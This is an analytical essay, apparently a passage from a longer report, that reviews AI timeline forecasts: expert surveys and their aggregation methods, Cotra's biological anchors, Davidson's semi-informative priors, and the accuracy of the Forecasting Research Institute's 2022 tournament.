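A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three points exactly. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. If $k$ is 1, a curve through the middle point gives 16% at 5 years and 97% at 100. A higher $k$ improves the early figure but pushes the late one further above 90%, and a lower $k$ does the reverse. No gamma curve can fully represent this respondent's view that HLMI could come very soon or take a century.

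The organizers then averaged the curves of all $N$ respondents, year by year:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(t)$$

The pooled 50% date is the year when $\bar F(t)$ reaches one half. A few confident people can greatly affect an average like this. If nine people give a milestone a 1% chance by 2027 and a tenth person gives it 91%, the average is 10%, although nobody's own estimate is close to that. The pooled figure alone doesn't show whether the survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 reflects broad agreement or a confident minority.

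There are other ways to combine forecasts, and they can give quite different results. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. Their arithmetic mean is 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It then multiplies the two odds together and takes the square root:

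$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.10}{0.90}} \approx 0.0335$$

Converted back to a probability, this is $0.0335/1.0335$, or about 3.2%. The odds for 1% and 10% differ by a factor of 11, and the geometric mean falls midway between them in ratio terms. The arithmetic mean is much closer to the higher forecast on that scale.

Neither rule is right for every purpose. The geometric mean gives more weight to probabilities near zero, which is good if the people who gave them know something. But if one person in a thousand answers 0%, the geometric mean is 0% whatever the others answer. Some survey respondents did write "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. The arithmetic mean can include such answers without this problem. It also produces flatter curves, with more probability on very early and very late dates.

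Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers and, unlike the original analysis, combined the questions about tasks and occupations and reported the view of the median expert. His analysis gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A journalist could therefore defensibly report either a 50% chance by 2047 or a 20% chance by 2048 from the same survey.

Adamczewski also found that the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Many researchers seem unaware of how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% answered "not much" and 10% answered "a lot".

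With 1,714 answers about HLMI, we can be fairly sure what the average respondent would say, but not when HLMI will arrive.

### After HLMI

Grace and colleagues also presented respondents with the argument for an intelligence explosion once HLMI exists, in which AI takes over nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument had a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

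The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. In 2023, the median estimates for AI vastly better than humans at all professions were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within 30.

These figures put a rough ceiling on the survey's support for an explosive transition before 2040. The pooled chance of HLMI by 2038 is below 50%, because the curve reaches 50% only in 2047. If 20% of those cases led to a dramatic speedup within two years, the chance of such a speedup by 2040 would be below 10%. The true figure could be higher if a fast explosion is more likely when HLMI comes early. It could also be higher if AI speeds up research well before it can do every physical task, which the question didn't cover because it asked only about the speedup after HLMI.

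Four of the five medians on these topics were identical in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the fifth rose only from 50% to 60%. Researchers may have stable views, or those with no clear view may tend to choose numbers like 20% and 80%, whatever has happened since the last survey.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 round included forecasts for 32 narrower tasks. In 2023, Patrick Levermore judged whether AI had publicly achieved each task and compared the result with the median expert's probability. By his count, the experts had expected AI to achieve 9 of the tasks by then, and it had achieved 10.

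The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 earned by giving every question a 50% chance. Levermore also rescored the forecasts as if the experts had expected everything 1.5 times later or sooner. Both changes made the score worse, to 0.26 and 0.29, so the forecasts were not obviously too early or too late at that point.

The nearly equal totals make the forecasts look better than they were. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander listed the year by which the experts surveyed in 2016 gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached, and the year AI reached it, if it had. Eleven of the milestones are below.

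| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 survey | Reached by 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Sort previously unseen objects into classes | 2020–21 | Yes, 2021 |
| Provide phone banking as well as a human | 2022 | No |
| Translate as well as a fluent non-expert | 2023 | No |
| Recognize an object after one labeled image | 2024 | No |
| Build a 3D model of a scene from a video | 2026 | Yes, 2021 |
| Transcribe speech in many accents | 2026 | Yes, 2022 |
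| Read text aloud indistinguishably from a human | 2026 | No |
| Decode a language from subtitled films | 2026 | No |
| Decode a language from a Rosetta Stone-like text | 2036 | No |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam exam | 2051 | No |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | No |

Three of these milestones had forecast dates no later than 2023, and AI had reached three, but only one, sorting unseen objects, is in both groups. AI reached two other milestones years before their forecast dates and missed two that the experts had expected. Because errors in opposite directions cancel in the totals, the match shows that the experts had the overall pace about right, but not that they knew which milestones would come next.

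The survey counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could make AI do it within a year if it tried. Outsiders can't observe what a lab could do but hasn't tried, so a check that relies on public results will tend to miss some milestones that labs could already reach.

The forecast dates for eight of these eleven milestones had arrived by the end of 2026. AI has clearly reached at least five: the three from before 2023 and the two in mathematics. The rest are mostly matters of judgment. Translation and synthetic speech are now so good that a generous judge would accept both, and perhaps every milestone dated up to 2026, for a total of ten or more. A strict judge might still want a published comparison with human bank staff before accepting phone banking. Whether the 2016 experts expected too much or too little overall depends on the judge, but their dates for the two mathematics milestones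 were decades too late by any standard.

The later rounds repeated all the 2016 tasks, including some that AI could arguably do already. The gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so even those tasks got a pooled date in the future. Forecasts for tasks that AI could nearly do therefore look slow partly because of the method.

Some newer forecasts have held up better. In 2023 the pooled forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of two tasks by 2028: build a payment processing site from scratch, and download and fine-tune a language model on its own. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so both look achieved or very close. A forecast can be good even if the event arrives two years before its 50% date.

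### Mathematics

In the 2023 round, only six of the 39 tasks had pooled dates more than ten years away, and two of those were in mathematics. Respondents expected AI to prove theorems publishable in top journals in 22 years (around 2045) and to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years (around 2050). In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

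The 2024 round was no more optimistic. According to Todd, the median researcher that December expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians may need several years to validate the solution formally. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems, which put it past the milestone for publishable theorems about 19 years before the 2023 forecast and 40 years before the 2016 one.

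If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, AI took 21 months to do something that the median researcher expected to take about 30 years. The error is slightly larger under the survey's definition, which counts a milestone as feasible once a lab is within a year of achieving it. A lab that solved the problem in September 2026 had reached that point by late 2025 at the latest.

A 50% date can't be scored by itself, because someone who names 2054 might still give 2026 a small chance. Todd's forecast of a 7% chance by the end of 2027 has a provisional Brier score of 0.86 and a provisional logarithmic score of 2.66, both far worse than a 50% forecast would get. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, so the typical researcher probably did no better.

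The respondents seem to have made a similar mistake about their own profession. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which existing occupation would be among the last for machines to take over. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. But programming and mathematics turned out to be among the first kinds of skilled work that AI could do at a high level. People may overrate the difficulty of work they know well because they see its complications more clearly than those of other people's jobs.

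The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a high-quality machine learning paper around 2042, prove publishable theorems around 2045, reach HLMI in 2047, and solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2050. Putting the Millennium problem after HLMI isn't contradictory, since machines could surpass human workers at every task and still struggle with a problem that no human had solved. But the order suggests that respondents thought of advanced mathematics as one of the final steps.

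If the mathematics milestone really were one of the final steps before HLMI, its arrival in 2026 would suggest that HLMI is close. But the respondents may have had the order wrong, with mathematics being easier for AI, relative to other work, than they thought. This probably explains at least part of the miss, because a computer can check a formal proof, which lets an AI system make many attempts and learn which ones work. Skill at proofs is little help with wiring a new house, which the same respondents expected around 2040, because that involves handling cables inside unfamiliar walls.

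The failed forecasts are therefore stronger evidence about intellectual work than about HLMI, which includes every physical task. For something like AGI, defined by non-physical tasks, the researchers' dates are probably too late. The mathematics results don't show by how many years, and they are much weaker evidence that the date for wiring a house is too late.

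## Forecasts built from computing power and base rates

In 2020 and 2021, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, two researchers at Open Philanthropy, published forecasts that, unlike survey answers, show every step behind the date. Anyone can change an assumption and see how the date changes. Cotra's forecast depends on the cost of computing power, while Davidson's ignores nearly all technical detail and starts from how long ambitious research projects usually take.

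### Biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra estimated when a developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative model, meaning a single model whose copies would together count as transformative AI. Computation is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

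Nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would need. Cotra reasoned that the human brain proves general intelligence is possible, so the computation that went into producing a brain might be a guide. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that there are several ways to count it. One is to add up the computation a single brain performs between birth and age 32. Another is to add up the computation every nervous system has performed since the first neurons evolved. Cotra estimated this total by treating the average ancestor as a nematode worm and assuming about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time.

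The anchors with the most weight are closer to engineering estimates. They assume a neural network that does as much computation per second as a brain, and they use trends from existing systems to estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs. The total is then

$$\text{computation} = \text{FLOP per second} \times \text{seconds per example} \times \text{number of examples}$$

The middle term is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a company. Cotra considered it the largest uncertainty in the report and used three ranges: up to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

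| Anchor | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| All of evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
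| All of these are far too low | – | 10% |

These requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra projected three trends that make them easier to meet. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP. The probability that training is affordable by a given year is the share of the weighted distribution that a developer could pay for by then.

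The result was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The curve reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her alternative medians as 2040 under aggressive assumptions and 2090 under conservative ones.

Strictly, these dates are for when someone could pay for a training run. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, guesses that building the model and seeing it change the economy could take up to four more years. Epoch AI also suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors for a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. So despite its name, the forecast is mainly about capability, and it doesn't model how quickly firms would adopt the technology.

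### How far one assumption moves the date

A simplified version with only the medium-horizon anchor, which requires $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, shows how the trends determine the date. Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion at $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar, for a total of $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The requirement is 75 million times larger, or about 26 doublings away.

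Falling prices provide a doubling every 2.5 years and growing budgets provide one every two years, for a total of 0.9 doublings a year. Better algorithms provide another every $h$ years, counted from 2020. The run becomes affordable $t$ years after 2025, when

$$0.9t + \frac{t+5}{h} = 26$$

| Halving time for algorithms ($h$) | Years after 2025 | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 18.5 | 2043 |
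| 16 months | 13.5 | 2038 |
| 1 year | 11.1 | 2036 |
| 7.6 months | 7.3 | 2032 |

Cutting the halving time from 2.5 years to 7.6 months brings the date forward by 11 years, with the biology unchanged. (The example leaves out Cotra's limits on spending and prices, which hardly matter before the 2040s.)

If the true computing requirement is ten times the estimate, reaching it takes 3.3 more doublings, which adds only about two and a half years at Cotra's rates. The choice of anchor matters more because the anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion. The same equation gives 2027 for the lifetime anchor and at least 2060 for the evolution anchor.

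### The 2022 revision

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She now put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036.

The most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for a transformative model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could help build more capable ones. This also made short horizons more plausible. She had expected a transformative model to need practice at learning unfamiliar skills, which takes a long time per example, but a system that speeds up AI research might not need that practice. She therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to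 about the size of a brain would be enough.

She also expected hardware and algorithms to improve faster than her trend lines projected, because profitable AI products would attract more investment in research and AI might begin to speed up that research before becoming transformative. She corrected her 2020 figure for computation per dollar, which had been nearly ten times too low, partly because she had used the public rental price of a chip and large companies pay much less. Deep learning had also continued to improve with scale, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected.

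Research on DeepMind's Chinchilla model, however, pointed to a later date for transformative AI. It showed that large networks should be trained on more data than Cotra had assumed, so training a network of a fixed, brain-like size would take more computing power. Some readers objected to fixing the size, arguing that if a smaller network trained on more data can do the same work, the result should bring the date closer.

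A reader asked whether Cotra still assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every 2.5 years until AI sped up research, since newer data suggested that it doubled every year.

### The inputs against the record

Cotra's five-year forecast of the physical computation used in the largest training runs was very close, given that the amount grew several hundredfold. The blogger Scott Alexander's review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), reports that this computation grew about 3.6-fold a year. Starting from GPT-3, that implies about $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025, half of what Cotra's inputs imply.

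Cotra's spending forecast also looks good, especially compared with the alternatives. She predicted that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year, is estimated to have cost about $400 million to train. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Hadshar, who compared the two sets of forecasts, found it striking that the tournament forecasts were already wrong by 2023, even though they were newer and covered a shorter period.

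Cotra's biggest error was her estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can work directly on image classification, a narrow task with a clear score, but could not do that for a transformative model. Her argument was reasonable, but she warned that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of all the main inputs.

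The computation language models need to reach a given level of performance has instead fallen about threefold a year, halving every 7.6 months, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*. This estimate excludes improvements made after the main phase of training. Alexander attributes the difference to researchers having already found most of the easy savings in matching AlexNet, while harder tasks left more to find.

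The measurements still disagree. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a far higher rate from how little computation later models need to match earlier ones. A commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Cotra's original worry also remains, since nobody has yet trained a transformative model, and progress towards one could be slower than progress on the tasks researchers measure.

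Alexander reports combined growth in computation and algorithms of 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. The long-run rates in the example above multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year. With the measured rates for both, the example gives 2030.

That date also has a weak point, which is the cost of training. Five more years of 3.6-fold annual growth would make the largest training run about 600 times bigger. If computing prices fall as Cotra assumed, a run that cost $1 billion in 2025 would cost about $150 billion in 2030. Longer training runs could cover part of the increase, but the rest would require more spending.

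Alexander also cites a 2025 update by John Crox to a model that Davidson built for Open Philanthropy in 2023. The model added the effect of AI on AI research to Cotra's approach, and Crox's update moved its date for AGI to 2030. Faster growth in computation and algorithms alone brought the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate, which is much harder to measure.

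Alexander's conclusion that Cotra's date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" is a judgment about the future, and not everyone shares it. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The record so far contradicts one of Cotra's inputs, but her 8% probability for 2030 can't be scored for another three years.

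A wider range for that input would have helped. Hobbhahn, whose own version of the model had a median of 2036, complained that Cotra had used single values instead of probability distributions for the rates of progress. A forecaster who allowed for halving times anywhere from six months to three years would have given early dates a much higher probability, even without knowing which rate was right.

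### Can a brain say anything about a machine?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", he argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is no guide to how much a machine built on different principles will need. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, since they would have decades to do so if current methods were going to take until the 2050s.

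Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts much of this. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra describes, and he agrees that computation may not be the main obstacle. But he argues that the method still limits what one can reasonably believe. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He therefore gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and found it hard to understand estimates below 25% or above 75%.

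The reply works better for late dates than for early ones. If a brute-force route will be affordable by 2060, there is reason not to expect a much longer wait, because any cheaper route would only bring the date forward. But this doesn't show that the wait will be long. For 2036, Karnofsky set a floor of 10% and also a ceiling, saying he had little sympathy for probabilities above 50%. The floor has held up much better than the ceiling, which he supported partly by arguing that long-horizon training would still be too expensive by then. That argument depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra underestimated.

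Alexander argues that no new method has yet replaced scaling up neural networks. Yudkowsky's reason for distrusting Cotra's calculation therefore hasn't proved correct so far, though his expectation of an earlier date looks better than her median.

Alexander also thinks recent progress has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and it still isn't AGI. This seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can do, while Cotra's horizon refers to how much experience each training example requires. A model that learned largely by predicting the next word can do hours of programming work, so success at long tasks doesn't show that long-horizon training was necessary. If anything, it favors the anchors that require less computing power.

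Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, complained that the elaborate model added little to its assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. That was unfair to the work on spending and algorithms, but one or two rates did determine most of the answer. Nostalgebraist also mentioned that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on very little research.

### A forecast from decades without AGI

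Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, avoided all of these quantities. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and received only a yearly report on the field's resources and on whether anyone had built AGI. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

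The simplest base-rate forecast uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After $n$ failures, the chance of success on the next trial is $1/(n+2)$. With 64 failures by 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and about 20% over the 16 years to 2036.

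But Laplace's rule also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Herbert Simon was more cautious than that. Davidson therefore let the starting probability vary:

$$E(p) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Here $E(p)$ is the expected chance of success on the next trial and $1/N$ is the chance on the first. The number $v$, which Davidson calls "virtual successes", controls how slowly failures lower the estimate. He usually set it to 1. Laplace's rule is the case where $N = 2$ and $v = 1$.

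Davidson's preferred starting value for the yearly chance of AGI was 1 in 300. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364. The probability that the following 16 years all pass without AGI is $363/379$, or about 96%, which leaves about 4% for AGI by 2036.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of 1 in 300. It rises to 9% with 1 in 100 and falls to about 1% with 1 in 1,000. To choose a value, Davidson looked at how long other ambitious scientific goals had taken and how often technology transforms work and society. One of his lists had 11 research goals with a median completion time of 75 years. He called all these arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person's value could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

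Calendar years are also a questionable unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. If a trial is instead a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, many more trials fall between 2020 and 2036, and the central estimate rises to 8%. Using increases in computation instead of research gives 15%. Davidson gave these two versions and the calendar version equal weight, assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

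The formula is also useful for answering people who point to decades of failed predictions. If AGI was always likely to be hard, 64 years without it should barely change anyone's mind, because the yearly chance falls only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. A very low probability for 2036 has to come mostly from a prior belief that the problem would take centuries, which the failures since 1956 do little to support.

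The method's weakness is that it ignores evidence of AI's progress. By the end of 2026, the calendar version counts 70 years of failure, so it now gives 2.6% for the ten years to 2036, down from 4% for the original 16 years. It would give the same 2.6% whether AI had proved new theorems in that time or made no progress at all. Davidson presented his 8% as a starting point for people to adjust using evidence of how close AI was, and most of the evidence since 2021 is a reason to raise it.

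## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and specialists

Davidson left readers to adjust his 8%, and it isn't obvious whose adjustments to trust. AI researchers know the technology but have no proven skill at forecasting. Superforecasters are people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups the same questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

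The tournament was mainly about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Participants also forecast when AGI would arrive and how well AI would do on particular benchmarks. The institute has since scored the forecasts whose dates have passed.

### Teams, reasons and rewards

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the full report, released by the institute with *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), 80 were specialists, including 32 who worked on AI. The other 89 were superforecasters, though some of the institute's later posts give 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters.

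Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. In the third stage the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to write down their reasons at every stage. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that these explanations totaled more than five million words (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

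All participants answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. The institute counts 172 questions in all, while other accounts give 59, presumably because the institute counts each date within a question separately.

The organizers planned to pay prizes for accuracy only after the questions for 2024 and 2030 had resolved, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They also paid people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. Accuracy prizes would not motivate people on questions about 2100, because the wait is too long and nobody could collect a prize after human extinction. For these questions, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly guessing what other participants will forecast. This gives people a reason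 to think about the question, but it can also reward a group for agreeing on a wrong answer.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the debates, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants. Scott Alexander quotes this account in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). McCluskey also thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and found that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. If McCluskey is right about that suspicion, the long record of failed AI predictions may have made skilled forecasters too cautious just as progress was speeding up.

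### AI and clean energy

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to each of four AI results. Three are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

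| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The benchmark percentages are presumably the forecast chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions. The specialists were closer each time, but the four results are related, so they aren't independent tests.

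The specialists were also closer on training costs. They expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost about $65 million, while the superforecasters expected $35 million. A 2023 leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, and later runs cost far more.

The participants' one real excuse is that the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of the later spending followed from ChatGPT's success, which few people foresaw in the summer of 2022.

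Both groups instead overestimated progress on clean energy. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

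The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both areas, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy. The AI specialists may have done better because they understood their field, or specialists may tend to expect rapid technological progress and AI was the field where that proved right. Each area had different specialists, so two energy questions can't show which explanation is correct.

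The questions also differed in kind, because a benchmark score measures what a system can do in a test, while hydrogen prices and the amount of carbon captured depend on factories, subsidies and customers. Those are closer to the conditions that determine how quickly AI changes an economy, so forecasters who underestimate what AI can do might still overestimate how fast firms will use it.

### Why the overall scores were nearly equal

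Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The specialists did better on the AI benchmarks, but this advantage probably disappeared in the average because they did worse on clean energy, and because many other questions were about rare events, where forecasts of 1% and 3% get almost the same Brier score if nothing happens. With dozens of such questions, two groups can get similar average scores even if they disagree sharply about the few things that change quickly.

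Tournament participants were more accurate than educated members of the public who answered similar questions and scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. However, individual superforecasters and specialists did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

The simple algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. On a question about whether a country will use a nuclear weapon, the no-change rule predicts no, and in almost every year it scores better than a careful forecaster who estimates a 3% chance. Other questions were about quantities that change slowly, so the existing trend was a good guide.

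The no-change rule can't have done well on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot. Its good average came mostly from questions where little changed, so that average is poor evidence for using the rule to forecast AI. Someone who had applied the rule to every year since 1800 would have done well on most questions but missed the industrial revolution.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is like moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend.

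The median cancels errors that point in different directions. Suppose five people forecast that a benchmark score will be 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, and it turns out to be 35. Their errors average 25 points, but the median forecast of 30 is only 5 points off. If the score turns out to be 95, all five forecasts are too low, and the median misses by 65 points, more than the average error of 53. Aggregation can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, and most of the tournament's participants made the same mistake about AI.

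### Accuracy and views about 2100

One purpose of the tournament was to find out whether short-range accuracy shows whose long-range forecasts to trust. The groups' long-range forecasts differed widely. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median specialist gave 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI specialists. Clancy used these forecasts to estimate whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers, and the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts went into the estimate.

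Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. According to a comment under the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusual.

Months of argument barely narrowed the disagreement. At the start, the AI specialists gave AI-caused extinction a 6% chance and the superforecasters gave it 0.5%. The specialists ended at 3%, still about eight times the superforecasters' final figure, and Karger thinks news during those months could explain the change as well as persuasion. The institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most had kept their views.

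The 2025 scores didn't settle the matter either. The institute sorted participants into four groups by the accuracy of their short-range forecasts and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The results are weak evidence about whether forecasting skill helps over long periods. People who disagreed about 2100 had mostly given similar short-range forecasts, so the outcomes could reveal little about whose long-range forecasts were better. Karger had expected a "muddled" result for this reason, and compares the problem to telling a flat line from the beginning of an exponential curve. Luck could also have had a large effect, because there were only 38 questions and many were about rare events.

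*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. It suggests this is because people look for evidence that supports their existing views when results are less likely to embarrass them soon. That may be true, but even without this bias, someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

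In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people, 11 from each side of the debate. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to the best question they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen after that, and how soon.

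This limits what we can infer about timelines from the zero correlations. Whether AI will kill people depends on regulation and on whether developers can control their systems, and benchmark scores hardly measure either. The date of AGI depends more directly on how fast AI improves. A forecaster's accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks could therefore help us judge their AGI date even if it doesn't help us judge their extinction estimate.

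### The same question in percentages and in odds

The institute also tested how much the wording of a question affects the answer. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. Their median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the specialists.

The full 2023 report describes how the institute then asked people from the same sample again in a different way. It asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" after showing them ten probabilities for comparison, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The median chance of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

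The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. In later work, the institute removed the lowest example, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have used the smallest number available to mean "very unlikely". People who answer 5% may mean much the same thing, since 5% is near the bottom of a scale that runs to 100.

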